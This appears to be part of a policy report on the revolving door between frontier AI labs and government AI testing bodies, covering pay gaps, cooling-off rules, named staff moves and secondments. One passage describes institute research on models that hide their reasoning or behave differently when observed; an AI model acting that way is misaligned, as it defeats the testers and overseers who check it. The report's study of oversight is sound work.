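The expense of higher pay shows up in a budget, but the loss from a cooling-off period is hard to see because it consists of people who never apply. The evidence for higher pay mostly concerns recruitment and retention, and the SEC and FDA audits do not show that better-paid staff were stricter. The evidence for cooling-off periods bears more directly on behaviour, but it is mixed. It includes stricter insurance oversight, a doubtful result at the SEC and a temporary effect on electricity prices.

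Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their payroll estimates to model other policies. Extending the one-year rule to two years would reduce leniency by only 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%, largely because officials could still avoid the rule by staying under the pay threshold. Abolishing the rule would raise leniency by 1.7%. Doubling what officials stand to lose by being lenient, for example through closer monitoring, would halve leniency and reduce recruits by 4.1%.

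The model's figure for monitoring follows almost entirely from the assumption that the cost of leniency rises with its square. An official's preferred amount of leniency is then roughly the benefit divided by a cost factor, so doubling that factor halves the leniency. The model also leaves out what the extra monitoring would cost. Its small estimates of lost recruits cover only their number, while Law and Long found damage to their quality. But the model is right that staff can't escape monitoring by turning down a raise.

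Cooling-off periods can also apply to people arriving from industry, such as the SEC reviewers Kubic and Toynbee studied. Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* reports that these reviewers' bias takes several years to fade, so the usual period of one or two years may be too short. But a longer period would keep recent lab staff off the work an AI institute hired them to do.

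None of these studies measures the effect of raising pay and lengthening a cooling-off period together. Brezis and Weiss treat the two as partial substitutes, but the SEC's experience shows that they can also work against each other. Its large raises, meant to retain staff, threatened to push many of them over the salary threshold for a one-year cooling-off period, so the government exempted them in 2003. When the exemption ended in 2014, some staff gave up part of their pay to stay below the threshold.

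An American AI institute could face the same problem. The top of the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale, is $23,000 to $29,000 below the salary threshold for the one-year rule, so the rule doesn't cover testers on that scale. If the institute won special salaries to compete with the labs, its best-paid testers might cross the threshold. Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggest restrictions that tighten gradually as pay rises, which would remove the reason to stop just short of a particular salary. A government could instead apply the rule to anyone who had tested a lab's unreleased models, whatever their salary. That would include junior testers, whom the institute would probably have to pay more to compensate.

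## What AI institutes pay and what the labs pay

The results of the economic models depend heavily on the gap between public and industry pay. The most direct evidence of that gap for frontier AI comes from job advertisements, which give the salary an employer expects to offer a new recruit.

### How AISI builds its salaries

The AI Security Institute (AISI) hires technical staff at five levels, and most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. *Misuse Red Team*, an AISI job advertisement from September 2026, splits each salary into a base and a technical allowance. Staff receive both as ordinary pay, but AISI's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base. The last column below gives the calculated value of that contribution.

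| Level | Base | Technical allowance | Total salary | Pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,600 |

The total salaries have not changed since 2025. That year's scale, printed in the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist*, set the top salary at a base of £68,770 plus an allowance of £76,230. AISI has since moved £5,835 from the allowance to the base. A recruit at the top now gets about £1,700 more a year in pension contributions but the same pay, so inflation has reduced the real value of the offer.

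AISI still pays well by the standards of British public research. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, offers £96,000 to £115,000 for a senior post in its October 2026 advertisement *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* (June 2026) gives a salary of £100,000 to £162,500 for its director, who runs the institute jointly with the chief research officer. A senior researcher at AISI may therefore earn more than one of the institute's two leaders. Paying researchers much more would take their salaries further out of line with those of the officials above them.

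### Budgets and the American pay limit

DSIT says AISI has over 100 technical staff, and the director's advertisement gives a total of about 200 people. In its research budget plans, DSIT (2025) allotted AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations". A flat budget leaves little room for raises. In October 2026, however, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI, without giving a period. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, this would raise the budget to £100 million a year.

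Congress gives CAISSI $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISSI has about $15 million for fiscal year 2026, counting a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that is spread over two years. IFP also estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing power or outside contractors.

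The White House has requested $27 million for CAISI for fiscal year 2027. IFP thinks this would cover basic testing, but that CAISI would need at least $84 million to do all the work the administration's AI plan assigns it. A House bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July 2026 that the true need was closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He had earlier withdrawn an amendment to provide that much.

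More money alone would not raise US salaries, because federal law limits them. The top of the General Schedule was $195,200 in Washington in 2025. AISI's top salary of £145,000 is worth about $194,500 at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120 million into $161 million. The two governments' usual ceilings for a senior tester are therefore almost the same.

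CAISI can get around its pay ceiling for some hires. NIST, its parent agency, can appoint a limited number of senior scientists and specialists to posts outside the General Schedule, and some federal jobs are exempt from the ordinary hiring rules. IFP argues that CAISI will need these routes for senior researchers and team leaders.

IFP also supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST's work, including fellowships for technical staff. The foundation could ease the shortage of money, but if the labs contributed, they would be helping to pay the people who test their models. Congress would have to decide whether the foundation could take money from the labs.

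### The gap for a junior and a senior researcher

Two job advertisements from May 2026, both for similar work in London, allow a fairly close comparison. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* sought people to study whether models hide their reasoning or behave differently when observed. AISI expected to hire at level 4, or possibly level 5 for exceptional candidates. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist* offered £260,000 to £370,000 for a job on its alignment team, which tries to make models behave as intended. Anthropic describes the work as exploratory experiments on the risks of powerful future systems.

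The table below compares junior pay using the middle of AISI's level 4 and the bottom of Anthropic's range, since Anthropic asked only for "some experience" of AI research projects. It compares senior pay using AISI's highest level and the top of Anthropic's range.

| | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| AISI salary | £90,000 | £145,000 |
| Anthropic salary | £260,000 | £370,000 |
| Gap in salary | £170,000 | £225,000 |
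| Anthropic salary as a multiple of AISI's | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Gap after adding AISI's pension contribution | £156,300 | £203,400 |

The last row favours AISI because it leaves out any pension Anthropic provides. But income tax and national insurance would take about half of either gap, so the junior researcher who chose AISI would give up closer to £85,000 a year in take-home pay.

Other jobs at Anthropic pay more. An advertisement for a London team that trains models offered £250,000 to £435,000, and Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling* (2026) offered up to £630,000, more than four times AISI's top salary. AISI also needs some people with these skills, because testers have to understand how training produces the abilities they test.

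None of these figures includes equity. Anthropic states that full-time staff receive it on top of salary, but doesn't give an amount. If a junior researcher's shares were worth £100,000 a year, the gap would grow from £170,000 to £270,000, though the researcher might have to wait to sell the shares and their value could fall. For the most senior researchers, equity can be far larger than salary. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reported that some leading researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year, and that the company had offered equity increases of $20 million or more to keep people from leaving for a rival.

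Equity also makes moving from a lab to government cost more than the difference in salary. A researcher who leaves usually loses any unvested shares. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule against evaluating a company in which one holds equity. Under that rule, the researcher would also have to sell any vested shares or not evaluate that lab's models.

A pay gap this wide weakens promotion as an incentive, one of the remedies that worked at the SEC. The average SEC enforcement lawyer stood to gain 23% of salary from promotion. At AISI, moving from the middle of level 4 to the middle of level 5 brings almost the same gain, £20,000 or 22%. But moving to Anthropic brings a gain of at least 189%, and an AISI researcher at level 7 has no higher level to aim for.

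Closing the pay gap would be expensive but possible. Raising the pay of 100 technical staff by £170,000 each would cost £17 million a year, or 28% of AISI's £60 million budget. Raising it by the senior gap of £225,000 would cost £22.5 million, or 38%. Neither sum includes equity, employer taxes or extra pension contributions, and the labs could respond by raising their own offers. The new £120 million could cover the smaller sum for seven years if AISI spent it on nothing else.

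### Why researchers accept lower pay

Many people have taken the lower salary, including former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of them may have given up less than the table suggests, because the comparison only holds for people the labs would have hired. A researcher without an offer from a lab might otherwise work at a university or the Turing Institute, and AISI may well pay more than either.

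*Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the careers page of the AI Security Institute (AISI), promises people who could have joined a lab that they will have influence over how governments and labs handle AI, plenty of computing power, and freedom to publish and to do research without product pressure. The page is recruitment material, so it is better evidence of what AISI thinks will attract people than of what does.

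In Bond and Glode's model, a regulator can pay less than a bank because its work serves a public purpose. This advantage is probably weaker for AISI than for most regulators, because a researcher who worries about AI can also join a lab's alignment team and work on much the same problems for nearly three times the salary. Nolan's report suggests that Anthropic's commitment to safety helped it win engineers from its rivals.

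AISI is one of the few places where researchers can study the whole frontier, because the labs can't easily match its access to their competitors' models. AISI has seen the reasoning traces (the working a model writes out before it answers) of several labs' models, so its researchers can compare how easy different models are to monitor. A British minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

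This access might also make a researcher more valuable to a lab later, so some recruits may see the lower salary as the price of training. Suppose someone spends two years at AISI earning £90,000 a year instead of £260,000, giving up £340,000 before tax. If the experience then raises their lab salary by £50,000 a year, they recover the money in about seven years.

### Vetting, vacancies and length of stay

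AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, but security vetting narrows the choice. The two lower levels of national security clearance, the Counter Terrorism Check and Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten. Not every post needs clearance. The red-team advertisement, for example, lists a basic check and a strong preference for people eligible for the lowest level.

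The rules restrict hiring most for work on chemical and biological weapons. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, a 2025 advertisement for AISI's team in that field, required candidates to be able to pass Developed Vetting, which it described as "largely restricted to UK nationals". AISI therefore has the fewest candidates for the work that only a government can do. British citizens can also be excluded because of where they have lived. A British researcher who had worked at a lab in San Francisco for the past five years would usually have to wait for clearance, while one who had worked at Google DeepMind in London would not.

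There is little sign that the AI Security Institute (AISI) has many empty posts. On 12 October 2026 its job board listed eight openings, four of which only invited expressions of interest. By November its careers page listed no open technical roles. By contrast, the FDA's drug review centre had hundreds of vacancies before its pay reform. But AISI's budget at the time was meant to keep it the same size, so the short list may reflect a lack of money for new posts as much as success in filling old ones. The share of candidates who turn down an offer would be a better measure of whether the pay is too low.

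AISI asks for fairly short commitments. Its 2025 advertisement, *Research Director*, set a minimum of 12 months and allowed for a secondment. The holder of the director's post is expected to stay three years, but the contract does not require it. Someone who leaves after a year will have worked on only a few rounds of model releases, and colleagues will have had little time to learn from that person.

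The labs lose people quickly as well. Nolan cites a 2025 report by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, which found that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, Google DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. These figures are more than a year old, but they suggest that some turnover at an institute is normal for the field and that very high pay does not prevent it. DeepMind has also reportedly barred some researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months while continuing to pay their salaries. A government that did the same could impose a cooling-off period without reducing its testers' income, though it would be paying people who no longer worked for it.

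The US administration's response to the pay gap is to accept that staff will leave. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the July hearing that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector and that CAISSI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Brezis and Weiss would combine such short stays with a waiting period. But the one-year cooling-off rule does not cover testers on the General Schedule, so a tester who joined a lab could immediately contact CAISSI on the lab's behalf, except about matters the tester had handled.

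## Lab staff in government and officials in labs: the British, American and European cases

Journalists and governments have documented only a few moves between frontier labs and the people who oversee them, and most involve leaders. A junior tester who changes jobs seldom makes the news. These cases illustrate how moves can lead to skill, leniency, leaks and lost experience, but they are not enough to estimate how often staff move or how often a move does harm.

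### AISI's recruits from the labs

Jade Leung left OpenAI in 2023 to become chief technology officer of the new British institute, AISI. Markson (2025) reports in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* that she also became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025 and divided her time between Downing Street and AISI.

Geoffrey Irving joined the AI Safety Institute from Google DeepMind, after two years at OpenAI and time at Google Brain, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024). In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that one of his reasons was that coordination on AI was important and short of resources. He agreed to join in December 2023 and started in April 2024.

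Irving's *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave in 2026, describes some of what a lab researcher can do for a government. In his first few days he checked the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises AI companies made in May 2024. At first he spent about 80% of his advisory time on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end he spent the same share advising most of AISI's research teams, on topics from statistics to elicitation.

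He also says he left DeepMind believing that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside the labs. He now calls that "a bad take" and blames his "AI lab blinders". He thinks groupthink and shared tastes limit the labs' safety teams to a fairly narrow range of strategies. Even an honest recruit from a lab can neglect the risks that lab researchers neglect. His account is one person's recollection and concerns research priorities, not test results, but it is first-hand evidence of the cultural entanglement that Kalkar and colleagues worry about.

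### Who has left AISI

In September 2026 Leung gave up both full-time jobs because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. Irving left for family reasons and is starting an alignment research nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area. He planned to keep advising AISI. By November AISI's *Careers* page listed Irving as "Former Chief Scientist" and Yarin Gal, a professor who had also helped lead its research, as "Former Research Director". The page did not list a new post for Gal.

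Leung and Irving did not go to labs, so nothing suggests that a lab rewarded either of them for leniency. This is only limited reassurance, because in the small model of effort an official's behaviour depends on the job they hope for while in office, and people often end up somewhere else.

Both kept a formal link with AISI. This lets AISI keep some of their knowledge, but it creates a new conflict of interest to manage. If Irving's nonprofit took money from a lab, for example, AISI would be taking advice from someone who depended on a company it tests.

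AISI also lost experience when it changed its director twice within about a year. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, moved up to a senior post at DSIT in 2025. Adam Beaumont, who had led AI work at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him on an interim basis (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*) and returned to GCHQ in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* names Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and long-standing government adviser, as the new director, and Nate Burnikell, who has spent a decade in government departments, as chief strategy officer. Both signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) as directors at the end of November.

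None of these directors made a career in a frontier lab. They have fewer old friends there to please, but they must rely on their technical staff to notice when a lab's explanation is incomplete. They rely even more on the remaining staff when the chief scientist and the chief technology officer leave in the same year.

### Investors on the board

When Ian Hogarth, a venture capitalist, became chair of AISI, he owned stakes in Anthropic and three other companies whose business fell directly within the institute's work. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out the terms he accepted in June 2023. He sold his shares in Anthropic and two of the others at their value on the day he became chair, so he gained nothing from any later rise in price. He gave up any personal gain from the fourth company. He also promised to take no part in buying decisions that involved companies he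 had invested in, and not to share what he learned as chair with his outside interests, including his venture capital firm.

Those terms removed most of the board member's financial motive for leniency towards Anthropic. They would not do the same for someone who expects a future salary from a lab, because that person has no shares to sell.

Matt Clifford helped to set up the body that became AISI. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, from early 2025, lists him as both the institute's vice-chair and the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities. His conditions as adviser covered his investments in detail and barred him from advising his own investment firm for ten weeks after the job ended, but they did not include a waiting period before he could work for a lab. He left the adviser's post in July 2025, and in September 2026 Anthropic made him managing director of international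 affairs, in charge of its dealings with governments outside North America.

Clifford meant to stay on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science and holds a commercial licence with Anthropic. According to the science minister's letter to Parliament (McDonald, 2026), officials had known of the plan since 31 July. In August they agreed that he would withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic. On 4 September the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Two days later Clifford decided to resign. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* contrasts his account, that he chose to go, with a report in *The Guardian* that senior MPs had forced him out. It adds that nobody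 has accused him of impropriety.

Clifford agreed to stay at ARIA until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, and during those two months ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic. A research funder can do without one supplier for a while, but if the head of an AI institute had the same tie to Anthropic, the institute could not stop dealing with the company without leaving one of the leading labs untested.

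*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September, a week after the news of Clifford's job, that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. No evidence links the two events, but a lab that can refuse a test has less need to win the tester's goodwill.

### British exit rules since ACOBA closed

Until the government closed it on 13 October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised former British ministers and the most senior officials on which jobs they could take. *Revolving-doors shakeup* (Markson, 2025) reports that Eric Pickles, who once chaired the committee, told MPs it was "next to useless". Former ministers now apply to the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards, according to the official notice of *ACOBA's closure*, and the most senior officials apply to the Civil Service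 Commission, which already regulated recruitment. In Civil Service World's *The end of Acoba*, the committee's last chair warned that reorganisation alone would not be enough.

The reform changed little for an AISI tester, whose own department decided such cases before and still does. The main addition is an audit of how departments handle applications from lower grades, which the Civil Service Commission promised in *Advising on exits* (2025) to begin in 2026.

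The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* apply for one year after a junior or middle-ranking official leaves and for two years after a senior one does. Officials have to request permission only if the new job raises a specified concern. A tester joining a lab would usually raise at least two such concerns, because the tester will have dealt officially with that lab and seen commercially sensitive information from its competitors. The department can then approve the move, limit the work, impose a waiting period or advise that the job is unsuitable. According to the guidance, conditions or a delay cannot always protect sensitive information.

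The rules restrict testers less than they first appear to. Officials should not normally move into a sector for which they held "regulatory or commercial responsibility", but AISI is not a regulator. The guidance also treats a return to a former career as a reason for leniency, so a tester who came from a lab may find it easier to join one than a tester who came from a university, even though the former lab employee has more personal ties there.

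Departments publish their decisions about departing officials only for senior staff, so outsiders cannot see how they treat testers. Two published decisions concern DSIT officials who joined Anthropic, though neither had an AISI job title. Daisy McGregor, a deputy director for international AI policy, left on 28 February 2025 and started in Anthropic's policy division 18 days later. DSIT told her not to deal with the British government for three months, and for a year not to lobby for policies that would benefit Anthropic in particular. She could still work on the cooperation agreement that the government had just signed with the company. James Lowe, the head of AI engineering, left on 1 December 2025 and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day. DSIT told him not to use privileged information, but set no waiting period or lobbying ban.

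From January 2025 to March 2026 DSIT published decisions on ten people, of whom only McGregor and Lowe went to a frontier lab. DSIT (2026) lists departures in early 2026 to a think tank, two technology companies and the governing body of English cricket. The share of all senior leavers who join labs may be lower than 20%, because officials whose new jobs raise no concern need not apply and so are not listed. If 30 more people had left for such jobs, the share would be 5%.

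The time limits can also expire while a tie still matters. Rishi Sunak founded the body that became AISI after a 2023 Downing Street meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. ACOBA's *Advice letter* barred him from lobbying the government for two years after he left office, and Anthropic agreed to keep his work separate from its lobbying. Sunak left office in July 2024, so the ban ended in July 2026, when AISI still needed Anthropic's agreement to test its models.

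### The first leaders of the American institute

The US AI Safety Institute recruited the well-known alignment researcher Paul Christiano at the start, naming him head of AI safety in 2024 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). He had worked on alignment at OpenAI but left in 2021 and founded a nonprofit research centre. He had therefore been away from the lab for about three years, whereas Irving had only a few months between DeepMind and AISI. If the bias of industry recruits takes several years to fade, as Kubic and Toynbee's research on the SEC suggests, Christiano is the safer kind of appointment. But he would also have known less about how OpenAI worked by then.

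The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, moved in the other direction, from government to a lab. She had been a White House economic adviser. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that under her the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. She left in February 2025 and is now head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*.

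Even if Anthropic got easier terms than OpenAI, two agreements signed by one director would not be enough to tell favouritism from ordinary bargaining. There is also an innocent explanation for why Kelly left about two weeks after a change of president, since Duchin and Wang found that senior officials are far more likely to move when the president's party changes.

The permanent ban on contacting her old agency about matters she handled personally still applies to her, and those matters probably include the testing agreements. The ban does not stop her from explaining to colleagues at Anthropic how the institute approaches testing.

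### Collin Burns and the quarrel with Anthropic

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic, to run the institute. He was gone within days, and there are two accounts of what happened.

Mitchell (2026), citing unnamed sources and a department official, reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still in the process of joining when the department selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Donald Trump's first term. The official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

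According to MeriTalk, however, *The Washington Post* reported that officials asked Burns to resign as director after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also reports that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to the company.

The accounts disagree about whether Burns had taken up the job. This may be partly a difference in wording, since a new director spends most of the first four days on onboarding. The disagreement about motive matters more. The department gave no reason, but the *Post*'s explanation is plausible because the administration was then in open conflict with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restriction. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk.

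It was reasonable to object to a recent Anthropic employee as director, because the director would have overseen tests of a former employer's models and of its rivals' models. But the usual remedies are to make the person sell any shares and stay out of decisions about the company, and neither account mentions that anyone tried them. The concern would also apply to someone from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whereas the White House objected to Anthropic in particular, if the *Post* is right. This one case cannot settle whether it did, because nobody knows how the White House would have treated a director who had just left another lab.

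According to the *Post*, Burns's problem was that his former employer had fallen out with the government. The damage to oversight in that case does not come from an official being too friendly to a lab, which is the usual worry about the revolving door.

One drawback of excluding a lab's staff is that the government has fewer skilled people to hire. Suppose 300 people are qualified to run tests, 100 at each of three labs. A government that refuses anyone now working at one lab loses 100 of them. Researchers change employers often, so refusing that lab's former staff as well would exclude more people. If 30 people at each of the other two labs used to work there, the government would lose 160 in total. Many of those remaining would hesitate to give up unvested shares for a job that could end within a week because of a dispute they had no part in.

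Testers can also lose their independence from the government. If they see colleagues suffer for a connection with an unpopular lab, they may find it safer to report harshly on that lab or to treat the government's favourites gently. Either would distort the results as much as hoping for a job at a lab. Political disputes are also a poor guide to danger. While the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a risk, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's most powerful model.

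Fall had no such tie, but he also left soon, resigning in July 2026 after three months, as Mitchell (2026) first reported in *SCOOP*. A department official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, although the April announcement had called him "the next Director" and given no end date. Arvind Raman, who had been head of NIST for three weeks, became acting director, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November ABC News reported that there was still no permanent leader.

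An institute can recover from losing one director, but repeated changes are harder to recover from because each new director has to learn which tests the staff trust and rebuild relations with the labs. An institute needs those relations if it tests models by agreement.

### The EU's rules on staff and outside experts

The European Union sets more of its conditions in law. When the Commission began building the AI Office's technical side in 2024, it recruited technology specialists as contract agents, who work for fixed terms without the tenure of permanent officials. This let it hire faster than the EU's usual competitions allow, but it means many testers will be looking for another job after a few years.

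The AI Act also creates a scientific panel to support the office. The Commission can appoint up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms, and each must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The panel can warn the office about a model that may pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also bring in independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to evaluate a model. The independence requirement excludes current lab employees, even if the office needs their knowledge of recent models, though a researcher who has cut all ties with a lab could qualify.

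The EU's Staff Regulations cover staff departures and largely apply to contract agents too. Comparing the rules for an ordinary tester who joins a lab shows how much each system leaves to officials' discretion.

| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tester need approval? | Usually, within one year of leaving | No | Must notify the institution of any job taken within two years |
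| Can the government object? | The department can advise against the job or set conditions | It cannot block the job | It can forbid a conflicting job or set conditions |
| Lasting limits | Duty to keep privileged information confidential | Permanent ban on contacting the agency about matters the tester handled | Duty to keep confidential information secret |
| Automatic waiting period? | No | No, on the General Schedule | No |

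None of the three systems automatically requires testers to wait before starting work at a lab whose unreleased models they have tested. British and European officials can impose a wait, but their decision depends on how sensitive they judge the tester's information to be, and they may not fully understand it. A department without its own AI expertise would have to ask the departing tester's colleagues how sensitive the information was.

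### Former officials at the labs

The labs have recruited from other parts of government too. In February 2026 Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Appoints Chris Liddell To Board Of Directors*. It later chose Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who had worked in Barack Obama's White House, to manage its relations with governments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. Anthropic says Cuéllar had co-led California's working group on frontier AI, so he had advised the state on how to govern companies like the one he would later represent.

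Intelligence officers bring a different skill. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* investigation which found that OpenAI had hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic had recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs watching its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and the company's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency.

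Much of this hiring probably serves the public by helping labs prevent the theft of their models, since overseers cannot control a stolen model. It could still affect testing, because the agencies that know most about cyber and biological weapons also help to judge whether a model is dangerous. Their officers may come to see the labs as likely employers, as some bank regulators do with banks. There is no public evidence that this has softened an assessment, but such evidence would be hard to find because much of the work is secret.

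Political hires are harder to interpret as rewards for leniency. Liddell's appointment did not protect Anthropic from its dispute with the Pentagon. A company on bad terms with a government has a particular reason to hire people who understand that government, so a rise in such hires may indicate conflict between a lab and its overseers rather than good relations.

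## Secondments, inspectors placed inside firms and confidential information

Most of the people in the British, American and European cases changed employer outright. A government can also borrow staff from industry, appoint academics for a year or two, or station its own employees inside the firms it oversees. People in these posts work closely with an organisation whose interests differ from their employer's, and they take what they learn there to their next job.

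### Staff on loan from industry

The SEC founded its professional accounting fellowships in 1972, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2003). The four fellows who started in April 2003 came from Deloitte, Ernst & Young and PricewaterhouseCoopers, three of the largest audit firms. During their two-year terms, they developed rule proposals and answered companies' accounting questions. Under the SEC's *Professional Accounting Fellowship Program* (2022), fellows have the same responsibilities as permanent staff, but they must first end their employment at their old firm, so they have no right to return.

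In March 2026 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created to oversee auditors, announced a similar scheme. It will hire experienced auditors for two years to work on its standards (PCAOB, 2026). They will be full-time employees of the regulator, according to PLI's *PCAOB Creates Audit Practitioner Fellowship Program* (2026).

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets American federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits, but not from companies. Loans can last up to two years, and sometimes four. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could use the act to borrow a professor, and perhaps someone from a nonprofit evaluator, but not a researcher from OpenAI.

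The AI Security Institute (AISI) also takes secondees. According to its careers page, their benefits may differ from those of full-time employees. The page lists no other terms.

| | SEC accounting fellow | Loan under the 1970 Act | AISI secondee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The SEC | Usually the home institution, which the agency may repay in full or in part | Not stated |
| Who supervises? | The SEC | The federal agency | AISI |
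| What is the person kept from? | All matters related to the old firm | Matters in which the home institution has a financial interest | Not stated |
| Right to return? | No | Yes | Yes |

A secondee with a right to return already has the lab job and may risk only a promotion. In the small model of effort, an official with the whole pay gap of 200 at stake cut effort from 0.5 to 0.3 to please a lab that preferred leniency. If the secondee's promotion is worth 50 and the lab reacts no more strongly than before, effort is (10 − 0.02 × 50)/20 = 0.45. But the secondee's managers at the lab will decide on that promotion, and they may hear exactly how the secondment went. If they reacted five times as strongly, effort would fall to 0.25, lower than that of the official who hoped for a job.

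Secondees also keep their unvested shares. A secondment therefore costs a researcher much less than resigning, but it leaves them with a financial interest in the lab that a government would want an evaluator to give up.

Former employers can influence people who have nothing to gain from them. *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024), the SEC research mentioned earlier, examined the career histories of more than 250 SEC accountants and over 19,000 of their reviews of company accounts. Some of those accounts contained errors that the companies later corrected, so the researchers knew which errors the reviewers should have caught. According to the McCombs School of Business, review teams flagged 32% of these errors when no member had worked for the company's audit firm, and 16% to 19% when one had.

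These reviewers were checking companies their old firm had audited, not the firm itself. They asked fewer questions about the parts of the accounts that turned out to be wrong, and their questions were less likely to lead to a correction. The effect was weaker among people who had worked elsewhere between the audit firm and the SEC, a break that a lab secondee has not had.

### Academics on short appointments

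The SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant also takes professors for one-year terms. The Accountant reports that the office selected two, from Emory University and the University at Albany. *Who Benefits from a Revolving Door Between the SEC and Public Accounting Firms?* (Byard, 2020) draws on a year in such a post. Byard argues that the SEC has to recruit from the big audit firms because they know current practice, and that academics and the agency's own economists give it advice independent of those firms. Byard also notes that the accountants advise and the commissioners decide, which limits the harm one biased recruit can do.

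Academics who return to a university do not depend on an audit firm for their next promotion. They are less clearly independent in AI, where labs fund university research, supply computing power and employ some professors part-time. Their knowledge may also be less current. Byard makes a similar point about retired audit partners, who could replace serving partners without the same conflict of interest but may have left their firms before the latest tools arrived. Professors are probably most useful to an AI institute for work such as statistics and experimental design, which changes more slowly than elicitation.

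### Inspectors who work inside the firm

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Each operating site normally has at least two resident inspectors, who have an office at the plant and can watch routine work without an appointment. The NRC employs and supervises them, and it limits a posting at one site to seven years so that they do not grow too close to the plant's staff. The limit is a judgement, not an experimental finding, about how to balance that risk against the benefit of knowing the plant well.

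Inspectors on site can still miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole nearly all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The corrosion had continued for years while resident inspectors worked there.

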